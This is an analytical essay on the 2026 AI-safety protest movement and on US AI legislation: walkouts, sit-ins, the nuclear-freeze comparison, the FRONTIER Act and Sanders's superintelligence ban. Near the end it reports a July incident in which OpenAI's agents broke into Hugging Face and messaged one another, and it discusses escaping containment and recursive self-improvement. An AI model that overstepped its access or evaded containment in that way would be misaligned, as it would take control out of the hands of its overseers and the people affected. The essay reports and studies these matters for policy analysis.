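*Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), a notice for a planning workshop at MIT, states the walkout's demand most precisely. The demand is to pause AI development until there is a plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits. The table compares the notice and Irreplaceable's own material with what the insiders wrote.

| | Insiders | Walkout organisers |
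|---|---|---|
| Speed | The letter's signers wanted the ability to slow down later; Gao and Amodei wanted to slow down now | Freeze now |
| What it would cover | Mainly the most capable models and the automation of AI research | AI development in general |
| Who would act | Governments together, because nobody can easily slow down alone | The United States, through a national freeze and then federal law |
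| Reasons | Loss of human control, possibly extinction | The same, plus jobs, electricity bills, climate, privacy and democracy |
| When it would end | Not stated | When there is a plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits |

The largest omission is international coordination. The employees' central argument was that one company or country could not easily slow down by itself, which is why they asked for tools that did not yet exist. A freeze in the United States alone would not solve that problem. Humans in Control, a partner in the walkout, did address it. The group's long-term goal is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control, and it says grassroots pressure could not produce one without technical work on verification.

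The walkout's demands also leave out the technical safety agenda. Pachocki had named two specific weaknesses, alignment and monitoring. The organisers asked for a safety plan but did not say what it should contain or who would judge it, so under their wording a committee could end the freeze by writing a document. PauseAI, by contrast, wants a halt that companies could end only by producing evidence that their systems are safe.

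The organisers' additions came mostly from the movement's own concerns. The page's slogan is that people will not give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for AI profits. None of the five insiders mentions jobs, data centres or privacy in the quotations, so their statements support only "our lives". Leicht had worried that people with other grievances would take over a safety movement, but here people with those grievances started the movement and adopted the researchers' warnings.

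Irreplaceable quoted the insiders accurately but selectively. Altman's quotation stops after the first of his two dangers, and Amodei's sentence about slowing down appears under a banner demanding a freeze, which he does not support. Irreplaceable's home page goes further, saying that executives "openly admit they're building a doomsday machine" and do not care. The supposed admission is a harsh paraphrase of what several of them have said. The accusation that they do not care fits poorly with executives who had signed a request for ways to slow down, though they also kept building.

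The coalition's breadth helps it because far more people pay electricity bills than have read an essay about superintelligence, and a legislator will listen more to nurses and unions than to a few dozen people worried about extinction. But the coalition could win a law on bills or layoffs, count it as a victory and leave the testing of dangerous models unchanged. The timetable is also a problem, because Gao and Pachocki thought the labs needed to slow down soon, while Irreplaceable's plan would not put binding rules in place before 2030.

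### The nuclear freeze of 1982

Irreplaceable also cited the nuclear freeze campaign to encourage people to join. Its page says that in 1982 the experts called a freeze naive, a million people filled Central Park in New York on 12 June, and "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink".

The usual estimate of the crowd is a million, but the idea of a freeze came from an expert. Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union together stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The page also says that people "walked out in 1982", although the demonstration was on 12 June, a Saturday.

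The claim about the two governments gets the order of events wrong. They had been negotiating over medium-range missiles since November 1981, and President Reagan had proposed talks on long-range weapons in May 1982, a month before the rally. Relations became much worse over the eighteen months after it. In 1983 Reagan announced a missile defence programme, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, American missiles arrived in Western Europe, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks. In Congress, the House rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed a weaker version the next May, which the Senate voted down. The two governments did not agree to destroy a whole class of missiles until December 1987, and they never adopted the freeze.

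Historians disagree about how much the protesters contributed. Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), gives the peace movements in America and Europe much of the credit for pushing Reagan towards negotiation. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), dates the change in Reagan's policy to January 1984 and attributes it largely to his own alarm at how easily a nuclear war could start. Others give more weight to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985.

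The best evidence for the campaign's influence may be Reagan's offer of talks in May 1982, when support for a freeze was growing quickly. If the offer was partly a response to the campaign, the government gave arms-control negotiators some of what they wanted in order to resist a larger demand, much as lawmakers had granted married women property rights. The radical demand would then have produced a positive radical flank effect before the rally that Irreplaceable celebrates.

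The comparison also shows a weakness in the AI campaign. The nuclear freeze was meant to bind both superpowers, and its supporters stressed that each side should be able to verify it. That was their answer to opponents who said it would leave America weaker. Supporters of a purely national freeze on AI would have no such answer to opponents who worry about China.

### A sit-in in Washington and marches in London

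The walkout combined a radical demand with an ordinary tactic. Ten weeks earlier, one of its later partners had used a more radical tactic for a more moderate demand. On 10 August, more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses an OpenAI lobbying office. They unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and stayed for two hours until police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) names the organisers as the Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT, an anti-AI group.

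The sit-in was one of a series of protests in more than 20 states that called on politicians to "Dump Big Tech". Raya Gupta, one of the student organisers, spoke about jobs after college, clean drinking water and technology companies' spending on elections. Signs read "OpenAI bought my Senator". The organisers did not mention extinction in their explanation, which they issued almost a month before Coxon resigned.

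A legislator trying to sort AI groups into moderates and radicals would have had trouble placing Sunrise, which broke the law in August and backed a lawful walkout in October. A contrast effect is unlikely when the same organisation appears on both sides. The safety experts were more clearly separate from the sit-in, since the protesters had different grievances. But all of them were criticising OpenAI, and someone who followed the news casually might remember little else.

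In London the protests grew larger but stayed lawful. On 21 November, PauseAI held a rally of around 1,000 people, its biggest so far by its own account, to demand a moratorium until there were verifiable safety protocols and democratic controls. On 5 December, Extinction Rebellion and a group called Pull The Plug UK led hundreds of people from the BBC's Broadcasting House to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, demanding state controls on AI and on the growth of data centres. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), published by the small specialist site Auton AI News, reported that police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon. Both attendance figures are rough.

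A British minister who wanted to dismiss an AI proposal could now link it to Extinction Rebellion, whose blockades the government had cited when it wrote new laws against protest. But Extinction Rebellion and PauseAI marched two weeks apart with different demands, so ministers could easily distinguish the two groups if they wanted to.

### Whether protesters influenced the insiders

Insiders' words clearly helped the protesters, but there is much less sign that the protesters influenced insiders. When lab staff explained in 2026 why they were speaking, they mostly talked about their own work. Altman pointed to the security breach and Pachocki to unsolved technical problems. Anthropic's endorsement of the letter, which appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, cited the company's research on AI that helps to build better AI.

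Some signers of the letter published their own comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, hoped the letter would create "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate, and wanted them to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved. Shengjia Zhao of Meta thought that AI was advancing faster than society might be ready for. Laura Weidinger objected to "a mindless race" without assurances on safety or governance. None of the three mentioned protests or public opinion.

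This is only weak evidence that protest had no effect, because an employee who wants to be heard by managers and officials has good reason to cite test results rather than protests. Jeremy Corbyn had the opposite incentive when he praised Extinction Rebellion in 2019. The dates are more useful. The walkout and the London marches came after the letter and the September statements, so they cannot have prompted either. Earlier protests by PauseAI and Stop AI could have, but nobody quoted on Irreplaceable's page said so there. The clearest outside influence in 2026 came from the two nonprofits that organised the letter and collected signatures for it.

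Money also passes from lab employees to the protesters. Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026 and in August handed over its leadership to Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate campaign 350.org. The group accepts donations from employees of frontier AI companies but refuses them from founders and top executives. Employees can therefore help fund a movement against their employer's plans without joining a march, and the rule lets the group deny that AI companies' bosses control it. Outsiders may not find the distinction persuasive if much of the money eventually comes from people whose wealth depends on AI companies' shares.

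On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, published advice to lab employees titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had said much the same for years, but Bengio was a senior scientist whom lab staff respected. By then David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

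The case for leaving depends partly on how hard safety staff are to replace. People who stay usually argue that the work has to happen inside the labs, and in September they gained a second argument, that warnings carry more weight when current employees support them. Coxon's resignation made news, but the accusation was hard to dismiss because Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, confirmed it. Gao's five years at OpenAI also strengthened Gao's post. If everyone who was worried had already left, the companies could have described the critics as disgruntled former employees. General Electric came close to doing this in 1976, when it pointed out how many engineers it still had.

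Those who stay can provide that kind of confirmation only if they are willing to speak, and most employees of any company are not. Their leverage may also be temporary. If the letter's signers are right that the companies are close to automating AI research, the companies will soon need human researchers less, and threats to resign will put less pressure on them. That strengthens Bengio's case for acting quickly, whether by leaving or by speaking.

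Some researchers are now trying to start outsider groups. Katja Grace, known for surveying AI researchers about the future of their field, circulated a proposal in November for a membership group called Firebell. Members would sign one short statement calling AI an emergency and a grave danger to humanity. Grace (2026), in *Memo*, says the narrow design is meant to limit "message drift", which is what happened to the insiders' warnings once they appeared beside complaints about data centres. Such a group could keep its message intact, but it would probably attract fewer people than a coalition that also talks about jobs, and it would still have to decide what to ask legislators for. For now, its members would make noise. Grace suggests, for example, ringing bells outside a lab whenever it takes another step into danger.

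## What American lawmakers took up in 2026

Both the experts' proposals and the protesters' demands reached Congress in 2026. Some legislators wrote bills to require risk assessments, outside audits and incident reports. Others proposed a pause in AI development and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most mental work. Federal legislation was still largely stalled at the end of November, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The available evidence is therefore mostly proposals and legislators' explanations of them, with hardly any votes.

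| Proposal | Main origin | Who proposed it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (March) | Movement demand | Bernie Sanders | In a Senate committee |
| Bill to put the federal AI standards office into law (June) | Technical agenda | Jay Obernolte | A House committee approved it in June |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Technical agenda | Obernolte, Lori Trahan, Scott Franklin | In the House, not law |
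| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September) | Movement demand | Sanders and Greg Casar | Not law |
| Bill including a temporary ban on AI that improves itself (September) | Both | Ro Khanna | Not law |
| Anthropic's draft bill (leaked in October) | Technical agenda | Anthropic | Anthropic has promised to revise it |
| Dario Amodei's five principles (November) | Technical agenda | Anthropic's chief executive | An outline without bill text |

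### Two state laws from 2025

California and New York passed laws on the most capable AI models in 2025, when protests against AI were still small and rare. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required developers to check whether their largest models could cause a catastrophe and to be able to shut them down. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended more disclosure. Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written SB 1047, put much of that advice into SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

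California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing whistleblowers. But it does not require anyone outside the company to test a model, and it gives the state no power to stop one. New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law before she signed it in December 2025.

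Professional advocates and insiders did most of the pushing for these laws. Encode, whose lawyer received OpenAI's subpoena, was one of the sponsors of SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it. Alex Bores, a former software engineer, was the New York bill's author in the Assembly. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had been wary of stricter laws because it was unclear in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a law written too early could easily have been ineffective.

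Technical measures can therefore pass without a large protest movement. Safety advocates themselves produced the nearest thing to a contrast effect, because after SB 1047 failed, their next proposal looked modest beside it. But the two states agreed only to disclosure. Many of the 2026 proposals went further, to compulsory audits and powers to block a model, and protest might help to explain that change. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI rules across the United States and abroad. That influence would shrink if Congress overrode the law, as two of the year's main proposals would.

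### Audits in exchange for state laws

On 4 June Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Three weeks later the House Science Committee approved a separate Obernolte bill to authorise funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that works on testing AI, and establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

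The most developed technical bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July. It came out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). It would make developers of the most advanced models publish model cards, follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents, with heavier duties for larger companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte saying it would give developers "clear rules of the road". The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, including California's and New York's.

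That last provision suggests a motive unconnected with protest. In 2025 the Senate overwhelmingly rejected a plan to stop states from regulating AI without replacing their rules. A bill that replaces state requirements with federal ones has a better chance of passing, and companies that dislike following fifty sets of rules have a reason to accept audits in exchange. If so, the insiders who won the state laws did more to help the FRONTIER Act than protesters did. This is an inference from the bill's contents, and its sponsors may have had other reasons.

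Anthropic then circulated its own weaker bill. *Politico* published the leaked draft on 16 October, and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared it with the FRONTIER Act. Both bills would require outside evaluators, but the FRONTIER Act sets standards for who qualifies, while Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

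Under the Anthropic draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model. The judge would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom the draft made "viscerally angry", pointed out that the judge would not have to consider the harm of releasing the model. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It was better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including company security and what to do when a model escapes containment.

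Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas as a bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's explanation that Amodei's newest ideas were so recent that staff were still working out whether they could become policy. Cimino conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, attributed the planned revision to criticism from safety advocates. These critics were moderates attacking a more cautious insider, and no street protest was involved.

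Six weeks later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators would work inside the labs with access like that of employees.
- Speed limits would prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. One limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next.
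- The government would be able to hold back risky training.

Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also noted that Anthropic had already let outside evaluators in, and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the whole industry. So the administration, which opposed most new AI laws, had accepted part of the technical agenda, at least as advice.

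### A moratorium and a ban

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, came to the movement's demands partly through experts. In February he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at their research institute in Berkeley, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. On 25 March he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws requiring the government to approve AI products before release, share the gains with workers, and protect electricity customers and the climate.

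The bill's opening findings read much like the walkout's web page. They include AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that the technology wipes people out, and statements by Amodei and Demis Hassabis that they would favour slowing down if others did too. The moratorium resembles California's Proposition 15 of 1976. It stops construction until there is government review before release, a safety measure that experts might support. It also ties that review to wages, union jobs and utility bills, so Congress could satisfy the experts completely and the moratorium would still apply.

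On 3 September Sanders announced a second bill with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders' office, the bill would ban developing or deploying superintelligence and halt other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. The agency would monitor models for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of those capabilities. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also require the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, which the walkout's demand had left out.

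Much of the September bill follows the technical safety agenda, with a ban on superintelligence added. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would submit plans before they began and get approval before release. A board of scientists would advise the agency. Anton Leicht had worried that concerns about jobs and data centres would push extinction out of any bill that a broad movement helped to write, but this bill addresses extinction and leaves out jobs.

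The bill's weakness is its definition, which covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI as capable as a person. If Brockman was right, the bill would arguably ban a product already on sale. Reason made this complaint in the headline of *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of medical breakthroughs, but a court would look to the definition before his remarks.

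Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but did not endorse their ban, saying he wanted "a more measured approach". The experiments on radical flanks suggest that this kind of polite distancing helps moderates win public support. It is unknown whether it helped Steinhauser with any member of Congress.

### Where the two agendas meet

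In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reported that Khanna, a California Democrat, had already cited the risk of "civilizational extinction" in announcing a wide-ranging bill that included a temporary ban of the same kind.

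People inside the AI companies raised this subject. The lab employees' letter in July was about automated AI research, and in June Amodei had listed it among the risks that the government should test for, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, thought that full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027. A ban on recursive self-improvement is easier to defend than a ban on superintelligence because it covers a process inside a few companies that inspectors could look for, and it leaves existing products alone.

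The two agendas therefore share a concern but still differ on what to do about it. Amodei wants a speed limit and Casar wants a ban, and the difference matters because labs already use AI to write code and run experiments. A speed limit can allow that work while regulating how quickly one generation of models contributes to the next. A ban would have to distinguish models that help researchers from models that replace them, and no lab has a clear boundary between the two. If Casar's bill banned only research with no human involvement, it might resemble Amodei's plan. If it banned any use of AI to improve AI, it would halt most development at the leading labs.

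A merger would not show that protesters had influenced the experts or vice versa. Sanders's broad bill already listed an AI's ability to modify its own functions as a forbidden "precursor" of superintelligence, so Casar could have narrowed his own bill without borrowing from Anthropic. He might just think a smaller ban can pass.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, has been the most prominent critic of the insiders' proposals. After Amodei's first essay on slowing down, Sacks asked why companies needed Washington's permission to go slower (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). He told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy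 for major players*, 2026). When Amodei published his November plan, Sacks called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. The worry here is that audits and resident evaluators cost a small developer about as much as a large one, so Anthropic could afford them when a newcomer could not. Critics on the left share part of this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump foolish for saying that AI needed no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

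Supporters have a reasonable answer about cost. Franklin, a Florida Republican, said that the FRONTIER Act concentrated on the "handful of companies" building the most advanced models, so most newcomers would escape its heaviest duties. The July letter had already answered the question about permission by arguing that no company could easily slow down while its rivals sped up. That answer is only partly convincing, since Anthropic let evaluators in without waiting for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, answered the charge about motive by saying that the company had kept asking for regulation even when critics accused it of regulatory capture, but a company would say that whether or not the accusation was true.

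The leaked draft is better evidence of Anthropic's motives than anyone's statements about them, and it supports a different accusation from the one Sacks made. In the usual account of regulatory capture, a company seeks strict rules that crush small rivals. Anthropic's draft combined lenient rules with a court procedure that would make it hard for the government to act against any developer. Hashim thought Anthropic had suffered under a capricious administration and wanted protection from it. On that reading, Anthropic was protecting itself more from Sacks's colleagues than from competitors.

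The quarrel also involves guilt by association, but Sacks was trying to discredit the technical agenda because companies had proposed it, not because protesters agreed with it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative *National Review*, described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. An expert without ties to a lab might be less vulnerable to Sacks's charge and more vulnerable to being linked to a march.

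### What caught lawmakers' attention

Legislators most often cited the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a reason for their proposals. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked for containment rules in the FRONTIER Act and for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) linked his request directly to the incident. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the break-in at length, including the messages the agents had sent one another. It also quoted past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their technology outran their safeguards, but it did not mention protests.

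The incident does not explain everything lawmakers took up in 2026, since Sanders's moratorium came four months before it and the FRONTIER Act grew out of the June draft. The incident's main effect was probably on the tone and details of what followed.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI as they heard them. In late July, participants heard that catastrophe was a real possibility because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and the danger no longer sounded like scaremongering.

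This was a message test, not an experiment. Engagious published no scores, and it also changed other parts of the script, adding an admission that the subject sounded like science fiction and dropping a weak argument that AI makes people dumber. The July participants had also supported all six proposed policies, including federal testing, incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So the story seems to have made the danger more believable but to have had little room to raise support for rules. Most participants learned of the incident in the session, so legislators had probably heard of it well before their voters did.

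The results make it harder to credit insiders' warnings with the change. A warning from the head of an AI company did not persuade conservatives, whose representatives controlled Congress in 2026. But the script attributed the warning to executives, who have products to sell. Nobody tested statements by Evan Hubinger or Leo Gao, who wrote as researchers. Their statements and Coxon's resignation came after Sanders and Casar had announced their bill, so they cannot have prompted it, though the findings section of the March bill was full of earlier warnings.

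Opposition to data centres has had its clearest effect at the ballot box. On 3 November voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local measures across ten states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). That result gave legislators a strong reason to take up AI, though not necessarily audits. Concern about jobs probably had a similar effect. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that people were feeling these harms "right now", and in a 2025 poll extinction came last among the public's worries about AI.

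*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead. A survey by the same firm in March 2025 had found much the same. Public support of this kind can make a bill safe to sponsor, but it does not explain why the bills came in 2026 rather than a year earlier. The midterm elections help explain the timing. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said in September, according to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026).

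### Looking for a radical flank effect

The order of events rules out the simplest positive effect, that the demand for a ban made audits look moderate to people who had resisted them. Obernolte, Trahan and their colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act six weeks before Sanders and Casar announced their bill. The March moratorium came earlier, and some members might have preferred audits to a halt on construction, but none of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors has been reported as saying so. The reasons they gave were catastrophic risk, innovation and uniform national rules.

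The technical bills made no visible progress after September, when their contrast with a pause was sharpest. Amodei did use that contrast, presenting his plan as the alternative to a pause, and his November proposals were tougher than the draft his company had been circulating. But safety advocates had publicly attacked that draft by then, which explains the tougher proposals more directly than the contrast does.

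There is somewhat better evidence against a large negative effect. In July, three months after the firebombing of Altman's home, two Republicans sponsored a bill about catastrophic risk from AI, and Democrats joined them. In August, after students had occupied the lobby of OpenAI's lobbying office, Subramanyam wanted to strengthen that bill. Some members may have declined to back the bill because of these events, but they can't be identified from a list of sponsors.

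The most useful missing evidence is legislators' own accounts. British MPs have been interviewed about climate protest, but nobody has published similar interviews about AI with American legislators, or with the committee staff who write the bills and hear from both Encode and PauseAI. Internal emails from the weeks after 10 April or 20 October would be better still, because members don't write them for the public. Comparing state legislatures that had seen large protests with those that had not would help to separate the effect of protest from that of national news. On public opinion, Change Research finished its April survey three days before the firebombing, so repeating the question would give measurements from before and after the attack, though the July incident would also fall between them.

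All the federal bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and Democrats will then control both chambers. Sponsors will have to decide whether to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act unchanged, add Subramanyam's containment rules to it, or start from Casar's narrower ban. Trump, who told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, could veto any of these bills.
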